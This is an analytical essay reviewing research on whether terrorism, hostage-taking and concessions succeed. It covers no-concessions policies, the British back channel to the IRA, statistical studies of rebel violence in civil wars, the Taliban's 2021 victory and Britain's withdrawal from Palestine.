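The promise is also hard to keep. Once a group holds hostages, deterrence has failed, and refusing can protect only future victims. Suppose the government loses 100 by conceding, including the harm from encouraging others. By refusing, it loses 60 in an ordinary incident and 150 in a grave one, with many hostages or very prominent ones. It will therefore break its promise only in grave incidents. If one incident in five is grave, groups that understand this will put p at 0.2 and not attack. If two in five are grave, they will put p at 0.4 and attack despite the promise.

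A government can strengthen its promise not to concede by making the promise painful to break. If public humiliation added 60 to a leader's loss from conceding, he would lose 160 in total, more than the 150 he would lose by refusing in a grave incident, so he would refuse. Secrecy weakens this commitment because the humiliation follows only if the deal is exposed. If the probability of exposure is e, his expected loss from a secret deal is 100 + 60e, which is less than 150 unless exposure is more than 83 percent likely. A leader who can deal in secret therefore has less reason to keep his public promise, and groups that know this have less reason to believe it.

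### What the United States and Britain rule out

In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) traces the American policy to a series of kidnappings of diplomats rather than to a theory of deterrence. When Brazilian guerrillas seized the American ambassador in 1969, the United States held Brazil responsible for getting him back, and Brazil released 15 prisoners. When Uruguayan guerrillas seized an American police adviser the next year, American officials considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. They worried mainly that Uruguay would leave the problem to them.

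In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon, answering a question at a press conference, said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the group killed two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer became general U.S. policy.

The fullest statement of that policy is a directive that President Obama issued in June 2015. It rules out rewarding hostage-takers with ransoms, prisoner releases or policy changes, but it allows officials to communicate with them. Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families who paid ransoms. The State Department's 2006 manual had strongly urged companies and citizens not to pay, without forbidding it. The United States lets other governments make concessions for American hostages, and it still exchanges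 prisoners in wartime. It classed its 2014 trade with the Taliban for a captured soldier as a wartime exchange.

Britain says that it does not pay ransoms or make substantive concessions to hostage-takers. This policy leaves room for smaller concessions and does not rule out talking. British law is stricter than American practice about private ransom payments. In Britain, it is a crime to provide funds that one has reason to suspect will be used for terrorism. *Four Myths About Ransoms* notes that Britain has also banned insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists. Since 2014, the United Nations Security Council has called on states to stop terrorists from profiting from kidnapping, but it has not clearly prohibited paying ransoms.

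### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the best-known statistical support for refusing concessions. It compares the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten "concessionaires", countries that reportedly pay. The table gives the percentage of cases in which kidnappers won a concession from anyone, as reported by Jenkins.

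| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | 23.1 | 10.7 |
| British | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Concessionaires | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Brandt and colleagues modeled the number of kidnappings each month as varying randomly around an average rate, which could jump at dates estimated from the data, and measured how much that rate rose after kidnappers had won concessions. For 2001–2013, they found that such successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the set of countries. Countries that would otherwise have suffered ten kidnappings a year would have suffered between 16 and 19. For 1978–2013, the increase was 26 to 57 percent.

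The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Kidnappers who control desert territory and don't fear the police can take more hostages and win more concessions, even if neither causes the other. The comparison groups also overlap, since eight of the ten countries classed as making concessions belong to the European Union. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for American hostages than for hostages from the countries supposedly known for paying.

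Jenkins doubts that the American policy deters anyone. The Global Terrorism Database records 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016, with no clear fall after the policy began. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s. Americans were kidnapped more often than any other nationality he compares, and the British, whose government also refuses concessions, came second with 149. But about eight American cases a year is too few to show much about the policy's effect. The totals also aren't adjusted for how many Americans and Britons were within reach of kidnappers, and nobody can observe how many more would have been taken under a softer policy.

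Two other studies that he reviews found no evidence that kidnappers choose victims by their government's ransom policy. In one of them, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point conclude that jihadist groups mostly seize whoever is available. This conflicts with the idea that refusing to pay protects a country's own citizens, but it is consistent with the finding that successful kidnappings lead to more kidnappings. If a group uses a European ransom to expand and then seizes the next foreigner it meets, the payment endangers foreigners of every nationality, and Americans get no special protection from their government's refusal to pay.

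Refusal also endangers hostages, and this effect is easier to see. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of other Western ones. The other study, by the think tank New America, found that they freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three from Britain and one in four from the United States. Hatred of American policy probably explains part of the gap, as Jenkins says, but France was also at war with jihadists and got far more of its citizens back.

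Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. Brazil repeatedly met kidnappers' demands in 1970, and the number of prisoners it had to release for an ambassador rose from 40 to 70. The Argentine government refused, so guerrillas turned to corporations and raised their demands from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins thinks kidnapping declines mainly when the authorities catch the kidnappers and break up their organisations. This fits the numerical example, in which halving the success rate of attempts did more than any plausible promise.

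### Deals that stay out of the data

Secret payments make all these comparisons less reliable. Suppose two governments each face 100 kidnappings. One pays in 30 cases and hides 20 of the payments, while the other pays in 10 and hides none. Researchers record 10 payments for each. If the first country's citizens are then kidnapped more often, the data will show no link between payments and kidnappings, even though the kidnappers know which government pays more.

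Conversely, a government can refuse every demand and still fail to convince the groups it wants to deter that it refused. In 2014 an al-Qaida affiliate in Syria freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after Qatar negotiated his release. His family and both governments denied that anyone had paid, but many observers assumed that someone had. Some kidnappers even believe that rescues are disguised deals, according to Jenkins.

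In the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration secretly made the kind of deal it had publicly ruled out. President Reagan said in June 1985 that America would never make concessions to terrorists, but his administration then sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to persuade its allies in Lebanon to release American hostages. Three were released, but kidnappers in Beirut seized three more Americans in the autumn of 1986. This is an unusually clear case of captors replacing hostages they had released in return for concessions. That November, the public learned of the sales and that officials had used the profits to fund the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, which Congress had forbidden.

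American talks with Hamas in 2025 went less far. In March the White House confirmed that Adam Boehler, its envoy for hostages, had met Hamas officials in Qatar, although the United States had listed the group as a terrorist organisation since 1997. Two months later Hamas freed Edan Alexander, an American-Israeli soldier, without getting any prisoners in return. The meetings broke with past practice but did not violate American policy, which permits communication. Hamas still gained a form of recognition from direct contact with Washington.

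### Britain's secret channel to the IRA

Britain's dealings with the IRA are the best-documented case of a government negotiating with a group it publicly shunned. In July 1972 the Northern Ireland secretary, William Whitelaw, met IRA leaders in London during a brief ceasefire. The talks produced no agreement, and two weeks later the IRA set off 22 bombs in Belfast in under an hour and a half.

That September Brendan Duddy, a businessman from Derry, began passing messages between the republicans and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The political scientist Niall Ó Dochartaigh worked through Duddy's papers and described them in an Irish Times article, *Fake it till you make it*. Duddy invented his first message, supposedly from the president of Sinn Féin, to get the British to meet him. In 1974 he asked whether Sinn Féin, then banned in Northern Ireland, could contest elections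 there. Two days later the Northern Ireland secretary said in a speech that people who held Sinn Féin's views should advance them democratically. The government wanted republicans in politics too, but the public did not know that it had acted on a request from republican leaders.

The channel served the long ceasefire talks of 1975 and the hunger strike of 1981, and came back into use in the early 1990s. On February 22, 1993, the government received a message, supposedly from Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin, which said "the conflict is over" and asked for advice on ending it. Prime Minister John Major took the message seriously because his officials assured him that it was genuine. McGuinness denied sending it. Ó Dochartaigh attributes it to Duddy, two colleagues and the British officer who dealt with them. A review in The American Interest (2009), by a unionist who took part in the later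 peace talks, attributes it to a single go-between, Denis Bradley.

PRONI's *Messages Passed Between HMG and the Provisional Movement* (1993), the government's own file, records its answer of March 19 that talks could begin once violence had ended, even if the IRA gave that assurance only in private. The government would accept a united Ireland only with the consent of the people of Northern Ireland. The next day IRA bombs exploded in Warrington, England, killing two boys. A message of regret arrived through the channel, and the exchanges continued. In May, according to Sinn Féin, the IRA offered to suspend operations for two weeks so that talks could start. The government wanted a permanent end to the violence and did not accept.

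In public, ministers denied being in contact with the republicans. On November 1 Major told the House of Commons that talking to the Sinn Féin leader Gerry Adams and the IRA "would turn my stomach", according to Hansard (1993), the parliamentary record. Four days later his government sent a message promising exploratory talks in January if the republicans ended violence for good. On November 16 an interviewer asked the Northern Ireland secretary, Patrick Mayhew, whether any emissary had been in contact with the republicans, and he replied, "No, there hasn't", according to Sinn Féin's *Setting the record straight* (1994).

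The *Observer* exposed the channel on November 28, and Mayhew read out some of the messages in Parliament the next day. Hansard records that the unionist leader Ian Paisley accused him of lying and that the Commons suspended Paisley for refusing to withdraw the word. But the Labour opposition supported the contact. Sinn Féin published a rival record, in which it dated the renewed contact to 1990 and called some of Mayhew's documents forgeries. Mayhew corrected several errors, which he attributed to copying and typing.

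The disclosure may have done little damage because the secret terms were close to the public ones. Major had lied, or nearly lied, about the contact, but he had also told the Commons that he would talk to Sinn Féin once violence had ended for a significant time. John Chilcot, the senior official involved, later described his "immense relief" at Parliament's reaction in an interview that Ó Dochartaigh quotes in The Conversation. Within weeks of the disclosure, the British and Irish governments issued the Downing Street Declaration, in which Britain acknowledged an Irish right to self-determination, subject to the agreement of a majority in Northern Ireland. The IRA announced a ceasefire in August 1994, broke it in February 1996 and restored it in July 1997, nine months before the Good Friday Agreement.

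Accounts differ on how much the channel contributed. Ó Dochartaigh argues that it helped win the argument for a ceasefire inside the IRA and strengthened the officials who wanted republicans in a settlement. The reviewer in The American Interest gives more weight to the security forces, who had infiltrated the IRA by the late 1980s and claimed to be stopping four out of five of its operations. He adds that the channel's collapse pushed the two governments to take open control of the process. The Spectator also mentions other go-betweens, such as the Belfast priest Alec Reid, and doubts that Duddy's route was the most important. These accounts are fairly compatible, because an IRA that was losing had more reason to settle but still needed a way to find out what Britain would accept.

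### When talks are worth the risk

Most governments talk to terrorists eventually, so Neumann (2007), in *Negotiating with Terrorists*, tries to establish when they should. He thinks a group's view of violence matters more than its ideology. The IRA never gave up its aim of a united Ireland, but in the late 1980s its leaders concluded that violence was no longer bringing it closer. Neumann also thinks a group's leaders must be able to control their members, and that the government should begin formal negotiations only after the group has declared a permanent end to violence. In 1998 Colombia gave the FARC a demilitarised zone without such a declaration and before talks had begun, and the FARC used the zone to strengthen its hold on the territory.

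Neumann separates primary concessions, which concern the group's political demands, from secondary ones, which concern the fate of its members. A government can discuss amnesties with the group directly. Constitutional change should come only from broader talks that include elected parties, so that a small armed group cannot impose it.

Whether a group declares its ceasefire permanent is a weaker test of its seriousness than he suggests. ETA called its March 2006 ceasefire permanent, but it bombed Madrid airport that December, killing two people. The IRA avoided the word in 1994 and eventually ended its campaign, although it resumed attacks in 1996. Leaders who are still persuading their followers to give up violence may be unable to promise a permanent ceasefire, even if they are serious about ending the campaign.

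Duyvesteyn and Schuurman (2011), in *The Paradoxes of Negotiating with Terrorist and Insurgent Organisations*, are more sceptical of talks. They describe groups that used ceasefires to recover, such as ETA in 1998 and EOKA (which fought British rule in Cyprus) in 1957. They think this is most likely midway through a conflict, when a group has grown stronger but cannot win. Their examples are good evidence that groups do this, but a collection of broken truces does not show how often. The IRA's 1975 ceasefire is one of their cases, and Ó Dochartaigh reads it differently. He notes that the army complained that the IRA was getting stronger, but concludes that both sides were genuinely seeking a settlement while preparing for failure.

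Secret contact avoids some of these dangers. According to *Negotiation with Terrorists*, most arguments against negotiating do not apply to back channels, which give a group no public status and set no visible precedent. But the group still learns that the government is willing to talk. In a book reviewed in *The American Interest*, John Bew, Martyn Frampton and Iñigo Gurruchaga suspect that a British official went beyond his instructions in the early 1990s and hinted at concessions. They think the IRA took this as weakness and stepped up its bombing of London.

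### Counting concessions that nobody announced

If governments hide their concessions, published success rates are too low. In Abrahms's 2012 study, one of 64 campaigns against civilians succeeded. If governments had secretly granted part of a demand in five of the 63 failures, the success rate would rise from 2 percent to 9 percent. Matching the 60 percent rate of guerrilla campaigns would require secret concessions in about 37 of the failures, assuming governments never hid concessions to guerrillas.

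It seems unlikely that governments hide a great many concessions. They can conceal a ransom, a prisoner release or an instruction to the police, but not a troop withdrawal or a new state. Secrecy therefore distorts counts of small concessions much more than counts of the large ones that most campaigns seek.

Negotiations can also lead researchers to overestimate how often terrorism succeeds. Suppose a group fights ten years for independence and then disbands in return for an amnesty. A researcher who counts any benefit to the group will record a success, although the government ended the campaign without granting independence. The same mistake is easy to make with Northern Ireland. The settlement freed IRA prisoners early and gave Sinn Féin a guaranteed route into government, but Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom. Britain released the prisoners in exchange for peace, and had not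 interned or convicted them in order to have something to trade.

Even the existence of secret talks is ambiguous evidence that terrorism works. Britain exchanged messages with the IRA in the spring of 1993, while bombs were going off in English towns, but in those messages it offered the IRA little that ministers had not already offered in public. Someone who knew only that the two sides were in contact would probably conclude that the bombs were working.

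## Rebel violence against civilians and how civil wars end

Civil wars provide the comparison group that Pape's list of suicide campaigns lacks. Dozens of rebel armies fought governments in the 1990s. Some bombed markets and buses and others did not, so we can compare how their wars ended. All were strong enough to fight an army, so the comparison excludes tiny groups that would probably have failed whatever they did.

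Thomas points out that Abrahms's 2012 study comparing civilian and military targets excludes groups in protracted civil wars of attrition.

### How the wars of 104 rebel groups ended

In *Do Terrorists Win?*, Fortna (2015) compared 104 rebel groups active between 1989 and 2004. She measured terrorism using the political scientist Jessica Stanton's data on which rebels bombed unambiguously civilian targets such as buses, restaurants and markets. Fortna calls a group terrorist if it bombed such targets systematically and its attacks caused high casualties. Twenty-four groups met this definition, and none won its war outright.

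With only 24 groups, their true success rate could still be as high as about 12 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Fortna's stronger evidence comes from a statistical model that also counts settlements and controls for other differences between the groups.

Her estimated probabilities look very low because they cover only part of a war. According to her codebook, *Replication Data Notes for “Do Terrorists Win?”*, each observation is a stretch of a war with its own start and end dates, and there are 566 stretches, or between five and six per group. The first two rows of the table give her estimates, which appear to be for a single stretch. The last row is a rough conversion to five stretches, which assumes the probabilities stay constant and ignores wars that end in other ways.

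| | Terrorist rebels | Other rebels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settlement, in one stretch | 1% | 6.6% |
| Rebel victory, in one stretch | 0% | 3.4% |
| Either one, within five stretches | 5% | 41% |

Wars with terrorist rebels also lasted longer. At any given time, such a war was 59 percent less likely to end than a comparable war without terrorism. If that difference held throughout, a war with terrorism would last about 2.4 times as long, or twelve years instead of five. A longer war could suit a group whose main goal is to survive, but it is bad for one that wants a settlement soon.

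Fortna defines success generously. She ranks outcomes from worst to best for rebels as government victory, low activity, continued fighting, peace agreement and rebel victory, and counts the last two as success. She classes the IRA's war as ending in an agreement because the Good Friday Agreement came within five years of the date she uses for the end of the fighting, even though Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom. If terrorist rebels do badly even by this standard, they would probably do worse if success meant getting what they had demanded.

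Fortna's definition of terrorism lowers the success rate of terrorist groups because it excludes seven groups that bombed civilian infrastructure, such as power stations and pipelines, but rarely killed people by doing so. Three of the seven did well. The FMLN in El Salvador and the URNG in Guatemala signed peace agreements in 1992 and 1996, and the African National Congress won South Africa's election in 1994. But I think Fortna is right to leave the seven out if the question is whether killing civilians works, since cutting a power line puts a different kind of pressure on a government.

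### Other reasons the terrorists might have lost

Fortna controls for the most obvious differences between the groups, including the rebels' strength relative to the government, whether they wanted independence or a transformed society, whether their religion differed from the government's, and whether other rebels were fighting in the same war. She also controls for the country's population, income per person, terrain, region and level of democracy, and for how long the war had lasted. This improves on Abrahms's 2006 table, in which most of the groups that attacked civilians also had aims that no group achieved.

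Some of Fortna's terrorist rebels may have failed because they were fighting irregular wars, in which rebels typically avoid open battle. In *Does Warfare Matter*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2017) found that irregular civil wars last significantly longer than conventional ones, involve more violence against civilians and tend to end in government victory, while conventional wars more often end in rebel victory. Fortna's terrorist rebels also fought long wars with poor results. Her measure of relative strength only partly accounts for this, because rebels of equal strength can fight in very different ways.

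Foreign support is another possible explanation. Levy, Dudley and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomatic Statements and the Strategic Use of Terrorism in Civil Wars*, studied United Nations resolutions on countries in civil war and examined South Africa in more detail. Both diplomatic and material support for rebels were associated with less reliance on violence against civilians. If foreign support also helps rebels win, groups that spare civilians will do better partly because they have more of it.

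Restraint could also lead to outside support, rather than the reverse. Stanton argues in *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes* (2020) that rebels who do not target civilians can appeal to Western governments and international organisations for diplomatic support. She expects this to work best when the government is itself abusing civilians, because the rebels can then contrast its conduct with their own. If so, support is one of the ways restraint helps rebels, and a study that controlled for support would understate how much terrorism hurts them. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires knowing whether the support or the restraint came first.

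Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, warn that selection bias can distort simple regressions on the effects of violence. Rebels choose when and where to attack civilians, presumably taking into account how the war is going. Controls can't fully remove this bias, though only a large unmeasured difference could account for a gap as wide as the one Fortna found.

She also tested whether terrorism works better against democracies. It was less ineffective there, but terrorist rebels did not win against democracies either. Thomas's data on African wars suggest that democracies might be more willing to negotiate. Each additional point on a 21-point scale of democracy raised the odds that a government would hold talks with rebels by about 17 percent, but more democratic governments did not make detectably more concessions.

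### Evidence that attacks win talks and concessions

Thomas followed 106 African rebel groups month by month from 1989 to 2010, recording what they demanded and what their governments offered. She tested whether more attacks in one month led to more talks or concessions in the next. Talks are a reasonable measure of success because 36 of the groups had explicitly demanded them, and 64 percent of the concessions came in months when talks took place.

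Each additional attack raised the odds of talks by about 16 percent. Thomas predicts that the probability of talks rises from about 30 percent after a month with no attacks to nearly twice that after ten attacks and 88 percent after 20. The 30 percent starting point looks too high. She recorded 403 months with talks, and her model uses 2,220 observations, so at most 18 percent of them had talks. If the true starting point were 15 percent, ten attacks would raise the probability to about 43 percent, which is still a large effect.

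One more attack raised the expected number of substantial concessions by about 7 percent, and ten more nearly doubled it. Some of these concessions concerned matters such as where to hold the talks. When Thomas counted only political concessions, ten more attacks raised the expected number by about 56 percent.

Ten attacks in a month is far above the average of 0.36, however. The rebels' military strength mattered much more than the number of attacks. On Thomas's scale, which runs from much weaker than the government to stronger than it, each step up about tripled the expected number of concessions. By her estimates, rebels would need about 17 additional attacks in a month to achieve the same increase.

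Thomas controls for battle deaths, but her data on them are yearly, so she can't separate the effect of terror attacks from that of a wider offensive in the same month.

Wood and Kathman (2013), in *Too Much of a Bad Thing?*, used monthly data on African civil wars over the same period but counted civilians killed instead of attacks. They found that a negotiated settlement was most likely when rebels killed a moderate number of civilians, and less likely when they killed a very high number. They argue that killing civilians hurts the government more than the rebels, even when the rebels do it, because a government has to keep order to win, while rebels benefit from disorder. They also argue that the killing signals the rebels' willingness to fight a long and brutal war.

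The two put the turning point high, at about 400 civilian deaths a month, or nearly 5,000 a year, in an article for Good Authority. Wood had earlier written in *Doing Well by Doing Bad* that violence might become counterproductive as deaths approached thousands a month. The figures may describe different points on the same curve, since the chance of a settlement can start to fall well before it drops below what it would have been with no killing. But if the curve were symmetrical and peaked at 400, the chance would return to that no-killing level at 800 deaths a month, well below the thousands Wood described. I would therefore trust the general shape more than either number.

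Wood and Kathman suggest that rebels who become confident of winning may refuse what the government offers. A settlement is then less likely because the rebels are doing well, so the decline does not necessarily mean that extreme violence backfires.

### Why the studies disagree

Fortna's results look like a flat contradiction of the two African studies, but the three measure quite different things:

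| | Fortna | Thomas | Wood and Kathman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | Systematic bombing of civilians with high casualties | Number of successful attacks on civilians or officials | Number of civilians the rebels deliberately killed |
| Outcome | How the war ended, if it did | Talks and concessions | Negotiated settlement |
| Unit of time | A stretch of a war | A month | A month |
| Region | Worldwide | Africa | Africa |

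Fortna's and Thomas's findings probably differ mainly because they define violence differently. Fortna's data contain no high-casualty terrorism by rebels in sub-Saharan Africa, while Thomas classes 45 of her 106 African groups as having used terrorism. Many of the rebels whose attacks seem to help them in Thomas's study would therefore count as non-terrorists in Fortna's.

RENAMO, a rebel group in Mozambique, killed civilians on a huge scale, then signed a peace agreement in 1992 and became a legal political party. In Wood and Kathman's data, a case like this supports the idea that killing civilians leads to a settlement. Fortna counts it as a success for a group that did not use terrorism, because her measure covers bombs in public places but not massacres in villages. Her result therefore doesn't prove that rebels do better when they spare civilians, since some of the rebels in her comparison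 group were among the most brutal in the world.

Selective and indiscriminate attacks also work in different ways. Thomas argues that attacks help rebels when they single out local politicians and people who cooperate with the government. Such killings show that the state cannot protect its supporters, who then turn to the rebels for safety, and the government loses control of territory. She accepts that indiscriminate attacks can be counterproductive, so her argument is mainly about the selective violence that Fortna excludes. In her account, the government concedes because it is losing the ability to govern, whether or not it cares about the deaths, which is closer to denial than to punishment.

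Evidence from Afghanistan casts some doubt on the claim that frightened civilians turn to the rebels. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, used declassified military records and found that Afghans responded to insurgent violence against civilians by giving intelligence to the security forces. People may do this only where they believe the security forces can protect them, and in much of rural Africa during these wars no such force was nearby.

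The studies also measure different outcomes, and a group can do better by one measure and worse by another. Suppose rebels who attack civilians get talks in 30 of every 100 months and other rebels in only 20. If a month of talks produces a settlement one time in 50 for the attackers and one time in ten for the others, the attackers can expect 0.6 settlements per 100 months and the others 2. Thomas's finding that attacks help rebels and Fortna's finding that they do not would then both be correct. One plausible reason for such a difference is that a government may agree to meet rebels to stop the attacks while doubting that they would keep any agreement they signed.

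Thomas's example of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in northern Nigeria, fits this description. The Nigerian government repeatedly offered talks while the group was killing thousands of people, and in 2017 it freed several of the group's commanders in exchange for 82 kidnapped schoolgirls. The government never granted the Islamic state that Boko Haram was fighting for.

The effect of region is harder to isolate. All of Fortna's terrorist rebels were outside sub-Saharan Africa, so her data can't show how well high-casualty bombing would have worked there. African governments in these wars were often poor and controlled little of their territory, which may have made them easier to pressure. Thomas sees no reason to doubt that her results hold elsewhere, and points out that the mix of attacks in African civil wars resembles the mix worldwide. That resemblance is some evidence that the attacks are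 comparable, but much weaker evidence that the governments are.

### The Taliban's return to Kabul

On August 15, 2021, the Taliban took Kabul and won the civil war outright. Fortna classes them as a terrorist rebel group after 2003. Counting their victory changes her record from no wins in 24 cases to one, which raises the upper bound on the success rate from about 12 percent to about 18 percent. Her finding still describes what usually happens, but it is no longer true that such rebels never win.

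By the definitions used here, the Taliban fought mainly a guerrilla campaign, because they mostly fought soldiers and police. President Ashraf Ghani said in January 2019 that more than 45,000 members of the Afghan security forces had died since he took office in September 2014, which is over 10,000 a year. The Taliban also killed large numbers of civilians. In January 2018 they detonated an ambulance full of explosives on a crowded street in Kabul and killed about 100 people. The United Nations counted 3,403 civilians killed by all sides in 2019, and attributed slightly under half of that year's civilian deaths and injuries to the Taliban.

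The United States made the most important concession. In an agreement signed in Doha, Qatar, on February 29, 2020, it promised to withdraw all its troops within 14 months. In return, the Taliban promised to stop al-Qaida and others from using Afghanistan to threaten the United States and its allies, and to begin talks with other Afghans. The agreement also committed the Afghan government to releasing up to 5,000 prisoners, although that government was not a party to it.

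The Taliban probably did not win this agreement by killing civilians. Nearly all the civilians they killed were Afghans, and the American government had tolerated those deaths for years. It had other reasons to leave. It had lost about 2,400 service members in the war and had killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, and its president had long wanted to withdraw. One attack delayed the agreement. On September 5, 2019, a Taliban car bomb in Kabul killed an American soldier and 11 other people, and two days later President Trump called off a planned meeting with Taliban leaders at Camp David. Talks resumed within months, so the bomb did little to change the outcome.

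The American withdrawal required little trust because the Taliban could not attack soldiers who had already gone home. Their promise about al-Qaida did require trust, and in July 2022 an American drone killed al-Qaida's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in central Kabul.

The Afghan government, by contrast, could not escape the violence by leaving, and it was its own citizens who were dying. It released the prisoners under American pressure and began talks with the Taliban in September 2020, but it did not agree to hand over power, which the Taliban then took by force. They captured their first provincial capital on August 6, 2021, and reached Kabul nine days later. Local commanders often surrendered with little fighting. The American government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the most important cause of the army's collapse was the decision to withdraw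 American troops and contractors, on whom the army depended for air support and maintenance.

Attacks on civilians may still have helped. Bombings in Kabul showed that the government could not protect even the capital, and after the Doha agreement a wave of assassinations killed judges, journalists and officials. Those killings fit Thomas's account better than Schelling's, since they weakened the state and frightened the people who kept it running. It is unclear how much they contributed, because the army had lost its air support and expected to lose the war, which gave it strong reasons to surrender anyway.

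Syria is a second recent case in which a group with a history of terrorism won. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham grew out of the al-Nusra Front, al-Qaida's Syrian branch, which had claimed responsibility for many suicide bombings early in the civil war. Al-Nusra broke with al-Qaida in 2016, and its successor later governed much of the north-western province of Idlib and built a disciplined army. That army attacked Aleppo in late November 2024 and had taken Damascus by December 8. President Bashar al-Assad's allies could not rescue him because Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Hezbollah had been badly weakened by its war with Israel. During the advance, the group's leaders promised to protect religious minorities, which gave Assad's remaining supporters less reason to keep fighting.

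## Terrorism and independence in Palestine, Cyprus, Algeria and Aden

The Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had to destroy governments that had nowhere to retreat, but a colonial power can withdraw, as the United States did from Afghanistan. Violence should therefore be most likely to coerce a government when that government is a colonial power, and people who argue that terrorism works often start with colonial cases.

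In *What Terrorists Have Learned from One Another*, Hoffman credits the Irgun, a Jewish underground group, with hastening Britain's departure from Palestine, and thinks that nationalists in Cyprus and Algeria followed its example. In *The Four Waves of Rebel Terror and September 11*, Rapoport finds that anticolonial groups succeeded more often than any other generation of terrorists, but still only rarely and never completely.

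| | Demand | Main targets | Decision to leave | What the group obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palestine: Irgun and Lehi | A Jewish state in all of Palestine | British soldiers, police and officials | September 1947 | A state in part of Palestine, which their rivals governed |
| Cyprus: EOKA | Union with Greece | British forces, and Greek Cypriots it called traitors | February 1959 | An independent republic that could not join Greece |
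| Algeria: FLN | Independence | French forces, and Muslim civilians far more than Europeans | Vote on independence offered September 1959; agreement March 1962 | Independence and power |
| Aden: NLF | Independence, with no British base | British forces, Arab police and rival nationalists | Independence promised July 1964; base given up February 1966 | Independence and power |

The campaigns in Palestine and Aden were mainly guerrilla campaigns by the definitions used here, so even a clear success there would be little evidence of whether killing civilians works as coercion.

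### Palestine

The Irgun, under Menachem Begin, and the smaller Lehi, which the British called the Stern Gang, wanted to force Britain out of Palestine. From October 1945 they worked with the Haganah, the main Zionist militia, whose narrower aim was to make Britain admit more Jewish refugees. The three groups mostly attacked soldiers, police, railways and oil installations.

On July 22, 1946, the Irgun blew up the wing of the King David Hotel in Jerusalem that housed the British administration. The bomb killed more than 90 people, including many Arab and Jewish clerks. The Haganah had sometimes cooperated with the Irgun, including on this bombing, but largely gave up armed operations afterward, according to *Anonymous Soldiers*, a Publishers Weekly review of Hoffman's book on the campaign. The two smaller groups continued alone and increased their attacks from about nine a month to about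 24.

On February 18, 1947, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin announced that Britain would refer Palestine to the United Nations. He told Parliament that the League of Nations mandate had proved unworkable and gave Britain no power to award the country to either community or to divide it (Hansard, 1947). A minister was unlikely to tell Parliament that bombing had forced his decision, so these reasons are weak evidence against Hoffman. But Bevin's private views don't suggest surrender either. A month earlier he had told the cabinet that he favoured a mainly Arab state and that partition would be a "desperate remedy", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Behind the Headlines Bevin's Cabinet Papers Published* (1978).

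The referral was also not yet a decision to leave. A week later the colonial secretary, Arthur Creech Jones, told the Commons that Britain was not going to the United Nations to surrender the mandate. Britain was also retreating elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the Irgun. Two days after Bevin's announcement, Prime Minister Clement Attlee promised to leave India by June 1948, and the next day Britain told the United States that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey.

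Several events coincided in the summer of 1947. In July the Irgun held two British sergeants hostage to save three of its members from execution. Britain hanged the three men, and the Irgun hanged the sergeants. The threat had failed, though Britain carried out no more executions in Palestine. Mobs in Liverpool, Manchester and other British cities attacked Jewish shops, and newspapers called for withdrawal. The Royal Navy seized the *Exodus*, a ship carrying about 4,500 Jewish refugees, and Britain sent them back to Germany. India and Pakistan became independent. Britain ran so short of dollars that it suspended the free exchange of pounds in August. The United Nations committee on Palestine recommended ending the mandate.

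In September the cabinet decided to withdraw. Sources quoted in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *British Cabinet to Decide Today on Immediate Withdrawal from Palestine, London Hears* (1947) attributed the decision largely to the scandal over the *Exodus*. American pressure also mattered. Britain depended on American loans, and President Truman wanted it to admit 100,000 Jewish refugees to Palestine, which made it much harder to reach an agreement the Arabs could accept.

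These explanations overlap. In August Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, wrote to Attlee that Palestine was taking too much money and manpower and exposing young soldiers to abominable experiences, and that one could not have "a secure base on top of a wasps' nest". American Jewish World's *Anonymous Soldiers*, another review of Hoffman's book, puts the garrison at 100,000 men, a tenth of Britain's remaining armed forces. The attacks were one reason the garrison had to be so large, so they were partly responsible for the financial strain.

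Dalton's remark also suggests a kind of pressure that the earlier worked examples left out. Violence can reduce the value of what a government is defending, as well as increase the harm it suffers by defending it. In the first example, the government conceded only if conceding would avoid more than 120 in harm. If attacks on a base cut its value from 100 to 60, that threshold falls to 80. This works for a colony that a government holds for its harbours and airfields, but is much less likely to work for the government's own cities.

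This supports some versions of Hoffman's claim more than others. Wilson Center's *Anonymous Soldiers*, a summary of the book, credits the Irgun and Lehi with defeating the British. Hoffman's own, narrower conclusion, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Armed struggle*, is that the Irgun succeeded in "hastening and profoundly affecting government decision-making". In an interview, The Jerusalem Report's *Terrorism is rational*, he adds that terrorism usually can't dramatically change the course of history but can be a catalyst. Reviewers still disagreed. According to Mitchell's *New Book on Revisionist-Zionist Terrorists*, the Israeli historian Tom Segev doubted that the attacks had been crucial. The narrower claim seems right to the extent that the attacks brought the withdrawal forward, but Britain had few remaining reasons to keep Palestine.

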